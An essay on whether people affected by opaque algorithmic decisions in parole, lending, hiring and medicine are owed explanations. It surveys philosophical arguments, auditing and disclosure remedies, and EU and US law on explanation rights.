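A prisoner denied parole may care more about the reason than about who is to blame. Vredenburgh (2022) argues in *The Right to Explanation* that institutions such as parole boards owe people explanations. Her examples include a model that Washington, D.C. introduced in 2009 to help identify bad teachers. Some teachers lost their jobs and could find nobody to explain why.

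Vredenburgh bases the right to explanations on an interest in "informed self-advocacy", which means being able to influence the rules one lives under, plan one's life to satisfy them, and challenge mistakes or unfairness afterwards. She argues that this interest is especially weighty in institutions that have power over people who can't realistically avoid them, because such institutions are neither fair nor legitimate if people lack these abilities. In her view, opaque decisions threaten this interest, and explanations protect it better than the alternatives do, without imposing a burden that anyone could reasonably refuse to accept.

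One could object that explanations don't work better than the alternatives, since a person can contest a decision if she has evidence that it was unfair. Vredenburgh answers with the case of Kyle Behm, who applied for several low-skilled jobs that required a personality test and got none of them. A friend told him he had scored "red", the lowest score. Behm had bipolar disorder, and his father, a retired lawyer, filed a discrimination complaint. Most applicants don't have a lawyer in the family and would not have known how to use that score. To contest the decision, they would need to know why the employer thought the test was relevant to the job.

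Vredenburgh has fairly general explanations in mind. An institution should tell people its rules in broad terms, the main reasons for them, and what generally leads to the outcomes it cares about, such as repaying a loan. Experts should be available to help free of charge. The institution doesn't have to reconstruct how a network computed one person's score.

Knowing the general rule a program follows can be enough to show that one of its decisions is wrong. The Australian government used a program to find people who had been overpaid benefits. The program spread each person's annual income evenly over the fortnights of the year. Suppose a fruit picker earns $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then earns nothing and claims benefits for the other half. Her annual income is $26,000, so the program assigns $1,000 to every fortnight, including those when she claimed benefits, and calculates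 that she was overpaid. Once she knows about the averaging, she can show that she doesn't owe the money.

In that case there was a simple rule to disclose. For a neural network, Vredenburgh relies partly on techniques that build a simpler model with similar outputs. Rudin's objection to such stand-in models applies here, because some prisoners would be arguing against rules that gave a different result from the score. The approximate rules could still help prisoners plan and help the public debate the policy.

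Vredenburgh's argument is strong for the parole score, because a prisoner can't take her case to a competing board. If she knows that the score rises with fights in prison, she can avoid fights. If she knows that it depends mostly on her age at first arrest, she can't change that age, but she can object that the board is holding her childhood against her.

The argument is less useful to the patient, because no hospital rule determines whether she has cancer. She needs to know how often the classifier is wrong and what the second test involves. But if the hospital also used a score to decide who gets treated first, she would have the same kind of claim as the prisoner.

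### What an explanation might cost

*No right to an explanation* argues against a right to an explanation in most cases and for most kinds of explanation. It considers several popular versions of the right, including a right to an explanation of a specific bureaucratic decision and a right based on public reason (the idea that those in power must justify themselves in terms all citizens could accept).

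Another objection is that requiring explanations can make decisions less accurate. An explanation helps the prisoner only if it is true and someone independent can check it. The board can manage this if it fixes its criteria in advance, but it is harder when nobody knows beforehand which facts predict violence and the model has to find them. Suppose a board limited to three published criteria would wrongly hold 110 people out of 1,000 instead of 90. Twenty more people would stay in prison so that all 1,000 could know the rules. Vredenburgh requires that the right to an explanation be justifiable to each person it affects, and those twenty would have a serious complaint.

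Requiring simple models could harm people if those models make more mistakes, but whether it would has to be measured. Rudin's three rules for predicting rearrest suggest that a parole board might lose little accuracy by using a simple model. The objection to requiring simple models is stronger for tumour images, where they do much worse, but a patient also needs an explanation less than a prisoner seeking parole does.

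### Reasons, not wiring

Müller claims that someone who asks why wants a justification, not just a cause. He bases this on the ordinary expectation that people can justify what they do to others, which becomes more demanding as the stakes rise. He doesn't expect a machine to justify itself, because that would take far more moral autonomy than we currently credit machines with. The people who use the machine have to justify the decisions they base on it, and they can do so without complete transparency.

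The two trials show that justifying a decision can require something quite different from knowing how the network reached its result. The hospital can justify a second test without knowing how the network detects a tumour, because 99 of the 189 flagged patients had cancer and the test does little harm. The parole board can cite the same figures, but the prisoner can reply that nearly half the people with her result would have harmed nobody, and that she will lose years of her life. To answer her, the board has to defend imprisoning people on a probability of about one half, and a better understanding of the network wouldn't provide that defence.

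A complete causal account might even make the board's position worse. If researchers traced every step and found that the network had raised her score because she came from a poor district, the board would know why the score was high but would no longer have a reason to rely on it.

This example also limits Müller's point, because causes and justifications aren't independent. If the board says it is holding the prisoner because she is dangerous, when the score reflects her address, its reason doesn't support its decision. So the board needs enough causal knowledge to rule out unacceptable grounds. It could get some of that knowledge by changing the address in her record and running the model again, as auditors do, without learning how the layers work.

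### Treatments that work for unknown reasons

Doctors have long relied on treatments they couldn't explain. In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), Alex John London notes that they prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked, and that they are still unsure why lithium stabilises mood. He argues that medical knowledge of causes is often incomplete or mistaken, and that when it is, demonstrated accuracy can matter more than an explanation of how the results are produced.

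An explanation that is easy to follow can also make a bad treatment look good. Heart attack survivors with irregular heartbeats are more likely to die suddenly, so in the 1980s doctors gave many of them drugs that suppressed those heartbeats. But in a trial of two of the drugs, reported in 1991, 63 of the 755 patients taking them died, compared with 26 of the 743 taking a placebo.

London's comparison works only if somebody has tested the classifier as carefully as a drug. Aspirin is the same in every hospital, but the pneumonia network that Zech and colleagues studied did worse on images from a new hospital. A hospital that accepts London's argument should therefore test the tumour classifier on its own patients, and test it again when it buys a new scanner. Drug trials also measure whether patients get better, which cannot be learned from a classifier's accuracy on stored images.

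Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma (2021) give a more general defence in *Who Is Afraid of Black Box Algorithms?* They apply the reliability argument from Durán's earlier work with Formanek to medicine and conclude that doctors can have good reason to trust an opaque algorithm's output. But they add that trusting a result isn't enough to justify acting on it, because the doctor still has to consider what would be good for the patient. A doctor using the tumour classifier can believe that a flagged patient has about a 52% chance of cancer and still not operate until a second test confirms the cancer.

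In the parole case, it is harder to keep relying on the score's reliability in place of an explanation. Once the board acts on the score, the 189 people it flags stay in prison, and nobody can find out which 90 would have been harmless. The bank has the same problem with the applicants it refuses. If crime patterns change and the false alarms double, the board's records may not show the increase.

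Two equally reliable scores may also disagree about the same prisoner, as research on predictive multiplicity found with other models. The board then can't cite reliability as a reason to prefer the score that keeps her in prison. When two tumour classifiers disagree, a laboratory can examine the tissue, but the board has no comparable test.

### The charge of a double standard

Judges and doctors can't always explain their decisions either. In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, John Zerilli, Alistair Knott and colleagues (2019) asked whether people demand more of algorithms than of one another. They cite evidence that human decisions are often opaque, even to the person who makes them. We still accept justifications in terms of beliefs and goals, without asking what happened in the person's brain. They argue that we should therefore expect the same kind of explanation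 from an algorithm and not insist on details of its internal design.

There is substantial evidence that people can be unaware of the reasons for their own decisions. In an experiment that Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described in 1977, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row. About 40% chose the pair on the far right and 12% the one on the far left. When asked why, none mentioned position.

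Müller cites the charge that algorithms are held to a double standard, and agrees that people aren't very good at explaining themselves. He leaves open how far the demand for explanation should go. The charge largely doesn't apply to Vredenburgh's right to explanation, which covers bureaucracies as much as algorithms. Her opening example is Kafka's *The Trial*, in which a man never learns what crime he is accused of. She also thinks that requirements for algorithms should be at least as strict as those for people, and perhaps stricter, because software can now produce explanations easily. That last claim is too optimistic if the explanations come from tools that disagree with one another.

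There are other reasons to treat algorithms differently from judges. A prejudiced judge affects the cases in her own court, while one parole score can repeat the same mistake across a whole country. A prisoner's lawyer can ask a judge whether a new fact changes her mind, but the fact can change a score only if the score has an input for it. However, a score is much easier to test for prejudice than a judge, because anyone with access to it can change one fact in a thousand prisoners' records and compare the results.

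Holding human and machine judgements to the same standard would still require a parole board to give reasons for relying on a score. A pathologist who says that a cell "looks wrong" may be unable to say much more, and hospitals can accept this because other tests can show whether she is right. No comparable test can confirm a board member's feeling that a prisoner is dangerous, so it would be unfair to keep someone in prison on that feeling alone. If the board has to give reasons for its own judgement, it should also have to say what the score measures and why that justifies holding this prisoner.

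## Disclosure, audits and legal rights to an explanation

A parole board can say what its score measures only if the company that sold it has explained it, and the company can explain only what it knows. Lawyers and computer scientists have proposed several ways to get more information from boards and companies, each of which reduces some forms of opacity but not others.

| Remedy | What it can reduce | What it leaves |
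|---|---|---|
| Publishing code, weights and data | Secrecy | Readers' lack of skill, and the lack of any statement of the rule |
| Inspection by trusted auditors | Secrecy, and lack of skill | Experts who can't state the rule either |
| Cryptographic proof of procedure | Doubt that one fixed rule applied to everyone | Secrecy about the rule, and doubt about its merits |
| Datasheets and model cards | Ignorance of the data, labels and error rates | How the model combines its inputs |
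| Technical education | Lack of skill | Secrecy, and the mismatch with human reasoning |
| Audits of outcomes | Ignorance of how the system treats different people | The rule that produces the outcomes |
| Not using machine learning | The mismatch with human reasoning | Secrecy, and the opacity of human judgement |

### Who gets to see the files

In March 2023 Twitter published much of the code it used to choose which posts users saw, but withheld the training data and the models' weights. A programmer could see how the stages of the system fitted together, but not why a model predicted that a user would reply to a post. Even with the weights, she would have been in the same position as the bank's builder, who can see every number in the model but has no rule that explains its decisions.

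Publication can also help people cheat. A spammer, for example, could use a list of a filter's word weights to get past it. In *The Black Box Society*, Pasquale therefore favours "qualified transparency", in which a company shows its system to trusted auditors who protect its secrets and check its conduct. The EU introduced something similar in July 2026, when it amended its AI Act, a 2024 law that regulates AI systems according to their risks. Under the amendment, known as the Omnibus, the European Commission's AI Office can order companies to give access to their AI systems and explain them, and it can appoint outside auditors. These powers mainly cover systems that run on a company's own general-purpose model and systems built into the largest online platforms. National regulators generally remain responsible for a bank's credit model.

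Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford list ten limits of transparency in *Seeing without Knowing* (2018). People can see inside a system without understanding it. A company can hide an important document among thousands of trivial ones, or describe a version of the system it no longer uses. Disclosure may also change nothing if the people who read it have no power to act. These are good reasons not to rely on disclosure alone, but it can still be useful, as the case of the Australian benefits program shows.

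### Proving that everyone got the same rule

An applicant may want a more modest assurance, that the bank ran her details through the same model as everyone else's and didn't invent the 0.38 afterwards. In *Accountable Algorithms* (2017), Joshua Kroll, Joanna Huey and colleagues explain how an institution could prove this while keeping its model secret. They call the goal procedural regularity. For the bank, the method would have three steps:

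1. Before it takes applications, the bank combines the model's weights with a secret random number and runs them through a hash function, which turns any file into a short string. It publishes the string. Changing even one weight would give a different string, and nobody can work backwards from the string to the weights.
2. With each decision, the bank issues a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces a checker that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Here the statement is that the model behind the published string gives 0.38 for this applicant's data.
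3. The applicant's software checks the proof.

Kroll and colleagues discuss the American visa lottery, where such a check would have been useful. In 2011 the State Department cancelled the results because a programming error had caused about 90% of the winners to come from the first two days of a month-long entry period.

Proofs for large networks take a lot of computing, but less than they used to. Haochen Sun, Jason Li and Hongyang Zhang reported in 2024 that they could produce a proof for one run of a language model with 13 billion weights in under 15 minutes.

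The method works just as well for a rule that nobody can state. This makes it practical for neural networks, but a bank could also use it to prove that it had applied the same discriminatory network to everyone. The bank could also prove some facts about the rule, such as that race is not an input, though other inputs may carry the same information.

### Documents, lessons and refusals

Timnit Gebru, Jamie Morgenstern and colleagues proposed in *Datasheets for Datasets* (2018) that people who make a dataset should answer a standard list of questions about it, covering why they collected the data, who labelled it, how they cleaned it and which uses they advise against. Margaret Mitchell, Simone Wu and colleagues (2019) proposed a similar document for models, called a model card, which lists a model's intended uses and its error rates for different groups of people.

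The answers would reveal many of the decisions that Bechmann and Bowker found in their own Facebook models. Bechmann and Bowker regard this kind of analysis as a first step towards governing AI. A datasheet can also help a builder spot a possible shortcut before training. If a datasheet had recorded how much more common pneumonia was in Mount Sinai's X-rays than in those from the NIH, a builder could have guessed that a network might learn to recognise the hospital, but she would still have needed to test her network to find out whether it had.

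Education addresses what Burrell calls technical illiteracy. A borrower who knows what a threshold is can ask where the bank set it. But the data scientists in Kaur and colleagues' study had technical training, and most of them missed most of the planted faults. The EU has also relaxed a rule in its AI Act that originally required companies to ensure that staff who work with AI had a sufficient level of "AI literacy". According to *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, by the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, companies only have to support the development of AI literacy since the Omnibus.

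Burrell also suggests avoiding machine learning altogether for some critical decisions. The AI Act prohibits its use in a few cases. Since February 2025 it has banned systems that predict whether someone will commit a crime based solely on profiling or personality traits, though not systems that support a human assessment already based on verifiable facts about a crime. In 2020 a court in The Hague also ended the Dutch government's use of SyRI, a system that flagged possible benefit fraud, partly because outsiders could not check how it worked.

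### Testing from outside

Researchers who study housing discrimination have long sent pairs of testers, such as one Black and one White person with similar incomes, to ask about the same flat. In *Auditing Algorithms* (2014), Christian Sandvig, Kevin Hamilton and colleagues adapted this idea to websites. They describe five kinds of audit, in which auditors read the code, ask users what they have seen, send automatic queries and collect the answers (scraping), create fake users, or recruit real people as testers. They doubt that anyone can interpret a complex algorithm just by reading its code.

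Scraping and fake accounts often break a website's terms of use. Sandvig and other researchers sued the American government because they feared prosecution. In 2020 a federal judge ruled that breaking such terms was not a crime under the main law against hacking.

A paired test can identify a cause because it changes only one thing. If a lender's website accepts an application from "John" and refuses an otherwise identical one from "Jane", the name caused the refusal. But the test can miss indirect discrimination. A model that does not use names but penalises career breaks would treat these two applications alike, although more women than men take such breaks.

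Scraped or leaked records of real decisions would show that gap but not its cause, and an auditor would need many of them. If a lender approves 50% of men and 45% of women, for example, an auditor needs about 1,560 applications from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

*Gender Shades* (2018), by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, is one of the best-known external audits. They collected photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries, grouped them by sex and skin colour, and sent them to three commercial services that classify faces as female or male.

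| Error rate | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

A single overall figure would have hidden most of this, since Microsoft's service misclassified only about 6% of all the faces. The companies released new versions, and Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini, who audited the services without seeing the models' weights, reported in 2019 that the error rate for darker women had fallen to 1.5% at Microsoft, 4.1% at Face++ and 17.0% at IBM.

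They had also not found out what the networks were responding to. Vidya Muthukumar, Tejaswini Pedapati and colleagues (2018) altered the skin colour in face images and concluded that it was not the main cause. They then cropped out the hair and ruled out hair length. Their remaining evidence pointed to differences in the lips, eyes and cheeks, and suggested that make-up was a strong sign of a female face. These findings may not hold for every company's network.

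An audit of outcomes can't by itself show which rule a network uses, because many rules produce the same outcomes. A bank that approves 60% of men and 40% of women might have a network that uses sex, unbroken employment or a combination of facts that has no name. More tests would rule out some of these possibilities, but the bank's forty facts allow far too many combinations to test them all.

Auditors also compare only the groups they have thought of. Bechmann and Bowker point out that computer systems often fail to detect discrimination outside the legally protected classes, such as discrimination against people with allergies or people a model predicts to be depressed.

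Some governments require audits of outcomes. Since 2023, New York City has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to publish a recent bias audit. The audit must include an impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the rate of the group selected most often. If a tool selects 30% of women and 40% of men, the ratio for women is 0.75. Lucas Wright, Roxana Mika Muenster and colleagues checked 391 employers and reported in 2024 that only 18 had posted an audit. Employers largely decide for themselves whether the law covers their tools, so the researchers couldn't tell how many of the others were breaking it.

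### Testing with inside access

An auditor inside an organisation can examine the training data and what the model was trained to predict, and compare its scores with what later happened to people. Obermeyer and colleagues needed records from inside the organisation to study the software that predicted patients' costs. An outsider who submitted invented patient records could have learned which ones scored highly, but not how sick real patients with those scores were.

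An auditor who has the weights can also test what happens inside the model. Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks (2025) asked language models, including GPT-4o and Claude 4 Sonnet, to choose job candidates for interview. When the prompts included realistic details about the employer, interview rates differed by up to 12% between groups, in favour of Black candidates over White ones and women over men. The models' written reasoning didn't reveal the bias. In models with public weights, the researchers neutralised directions in the activations that tracked race and sex, which usually reduced the gap to less than 1%. This repair required access to the activations, although anyone who could send prompts could have found the gap.

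Auditors often need sensitive data, such as people's race, to compare groups, but European law restricts the use of this data. The Omnibus allows organisations that build or use any AI system to process it when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct certain kinds of bias. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that these organisations don't have to look for bias.

### What Europeans can ask for

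Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, prohibits decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects. It makes exceptions for decisions that a contract requires, a law authorises or the person explicitly consents to. When a company relies on a contract or consent, the person can ask for human intervention, give her point of view and contest the decision. Article 15 entitles her to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

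The word "solely" could have let credit agencies avoid these rules by saying they only calculated scores and lenders made the decisions. In the SCHUFA case, a lender refused a woman a loan after receiving information from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the details as a trade secret. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in December 2023 that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if, in the words of a summary by the law firm Arthur Cox, a third party "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into or end a contract.

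*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a judgment of the Court of Justice of the European Union, addressed what an explanation must contain. A mobile phone company had refused a customer, known as CK, a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. Dun & Bradstreet told CK that it had given certain data about her equal weight. In 2019 an Austrian court found that this was not enough for her to understand her score. The score she received indicated very good credit, despite the refusal.

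CK then had trouble getting that ruling enforced. A court in Vienna asked an expert what Dun & Bradstreet should disclose, and the expert listed CK's data, the formula, the value she received for each factor and the ranges of data that received the same value. The expert also wanted the company to provide a list of scores from the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the company's answer.

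The Court of Justice put more weight on whether CK could understand the answer. It held that people have "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the system worked and of the result. The company must describe, concisely and in plain language, the procedure and principles it actually applied. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step satisfies this duty. So if the clerk who worked out the bank's 0.38 by hand sent the applicant all her calculations, they might still not count as an explanation.

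The Court also held that a complex process doesn't excuse a company from explaining it. It suggested that the Vienna court could accept a statement of how far different personal data would have changed the result, which is much like a counterfactual explanation.

A company that claims trade secrecy must give the information to a regulator or court, which then decides how much the person may see. An Austrian rule that generally denied access in such cases was incompatible with EU law. A regulator could therefore act as one of Pasquale's trusted auditors and check whether an explanation matches the process that produced the decision, which CK could not have done herself. A proof of the kind Kroll and colleagues describe could also have shown whether the same process produced the score she received and the score that led to her refusal.

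### The AI Act's right to an explanation

Article 86 of the AI Act adds a second right. It applies when an organisation bases a decision on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III, and the decision significantly affects someone in a way she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can then ask the organisation to explain the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. The wording, reproduced in RGPD's *Right to explanation of individual decision-making*, doesn't require the decision to be fully automated, so it could cover a decision by a loan officer who considers the 0.38 along with other information.

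The right in Article 86 may add little in practice. An opinion article from AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, argues that it remains secondary to the equivalent right in the GDPR. It also applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right.

It is also unclear when Article 86 takes effect. Austria's social affairs ministry gave the date as 2 August 2026 in a consumer manual (Sozialministerium, 2025). The Omnibus then postponed the duties for high-risk systems. The duties for Annex III systems now start on 2 December 2027, and the duties for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, such as medical devices, start on 2 August 2028. Annex III systems include credit assessment, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

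The postponement applies to the first three sections of Chapter III of the Act. The right to an explanation in Article 86 is in Chapter IX, as the European Commission's *Article 86* page shows, and the Act's general starting date in *Article 113* is still 2 August 2026. Read literally, the Act already gives people this right. But the rule that classifies Annex III systems as high-risk is also postponed, so a bank could argue that none of them will count as high-risk until December 2027.

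An amended provision on older systems helps the bank's argument. If a high-risk system is already in use when the postponed rules start, the Act applies to its operators only if the design is later changed significantly. A bank that installs its network in November 2027 and does not significantly change its design later might therefore never have to give anyone an explanation under Article 86, although it would still have duties under the GDPR. Builders and users of systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.

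### American credit notices

The United States has no general right to an explanation, but since the 1970s the Equal Credit Opportunity Act has entitled rejected credit applicants to the specific reasons for the refusal. Under Regulation B, which implements the Act, a lender can't simply say that the applicant failed to reach the required score.

Under the official commentary on the regulation, a lender has to name the main factors in its decision but doesn't have to say how or why they counted against the applicant. The borrower in Svetlova and Arnoldi's example, who was told only "length of employment", may therefore have received an adequate notice.

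The commentary accepts two ways of choosing the main factors for a scoring system. A lender can compare the applicant's points for each factor with the average for people who just passed, or with the average for all applicants. Suppose an applicant needs 60 points and gets 42:

| Factor | Her points | Average of those who just passed | Average of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work history | 10 | 17 | 22 |
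| Debt | 12 | 14 | 13 |
| Payment record | 20 | 30 | 24 |

The applicant falls furthest short on her payment record, by 10 points, when compared with people who just passed, but on work history, by 12, when compared with all applicants. The lender could give either as the first reason, even though anyone can read the whole rule. A neural network doesn't give separate points for each factor, so a lender needs a method such as SHAP to produce comparable numbers, and has to choose a baseline for that too.

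The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a US federal regulator, concluded in *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) that a lender may not use a complex algorithm if this prevents it from giving specific and accurate reasons for adverse decisions. A lender's failure to understand its own method was no defence. A second circular, 2023-03, warned lenders against picking the nearest reason on a sample form if it wasn't the real reason.

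The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance*. This removed the regulator's interpretation that ignorance is no excuse, but the Act still requires lenders to give specific reasons, and Congress would have to repeal that duty. The CFPB amended its rules under the Act in April 2026, but the changes described in WBK's *Federal Regulatory Developments* concern lending programmes for special social needs. A lender that can't give accurate reasons is therefore still at legal risk.

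### Complying without knowing the rule

The bank's builder could meet much of the European standard without being able to state the network's rule. She can list the data the network used, explain that it learned from past loans, and give the cutoff. She can also run it again and report a change, such as a longer work history, that would have got the applicant the loan. The Court's suggestion about different personal data implies this may be enough.

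She would find it harder to describe the "principles actually applied", because one successful change to an application doesn't reveal a principle that holds for other applicants. If she described a simpler stand-in model instead, she might repeat Dun & Bradstreet's mistake of explaining a process that doesn't match the result.

SCHUFA and Dun & Bradstreet both relied on trade secrecy and did not claim ignorance of their own methods. The Court therefore didn't have to decide what happens when a company has disclosed everything it knows and still can't state the principles. Since the Court rejected complexity as an excuse, a bank that offered no explanation would probably lose, but it would have a much better case if it offered tested counterfactuals.

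American courts have also mostly dealt with secrecy, and have ruled inconsistently. In 2016 Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed a judge to consider a COMPAS score when sentencing Eric Loomis, although its developer kept the method secret. The court noted that Loomis could check many of the answers behind his score. It required future reports to carry warnings, including one about the secrecy, and said that a score could not determine a sentence. In 2017 a federal judge in Texas let Houston teachers challenge the use of secret performance scores to dismiss them, because the teachers had no way to check the scores for errors. The school district later settled and agreed not to dismiss teachers over scores they couldn't verify.

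The two cases depended partly on whether people could check the information used against them. A builder can often make this possible without understanding her model. She can give an applicant the forty facts, let the applicant correct any errors and run the network again. If the facts are right and the estimate is still 0.38, this approach leaves the applicant less to contest, even if the network produced that estimate for a bad reason.
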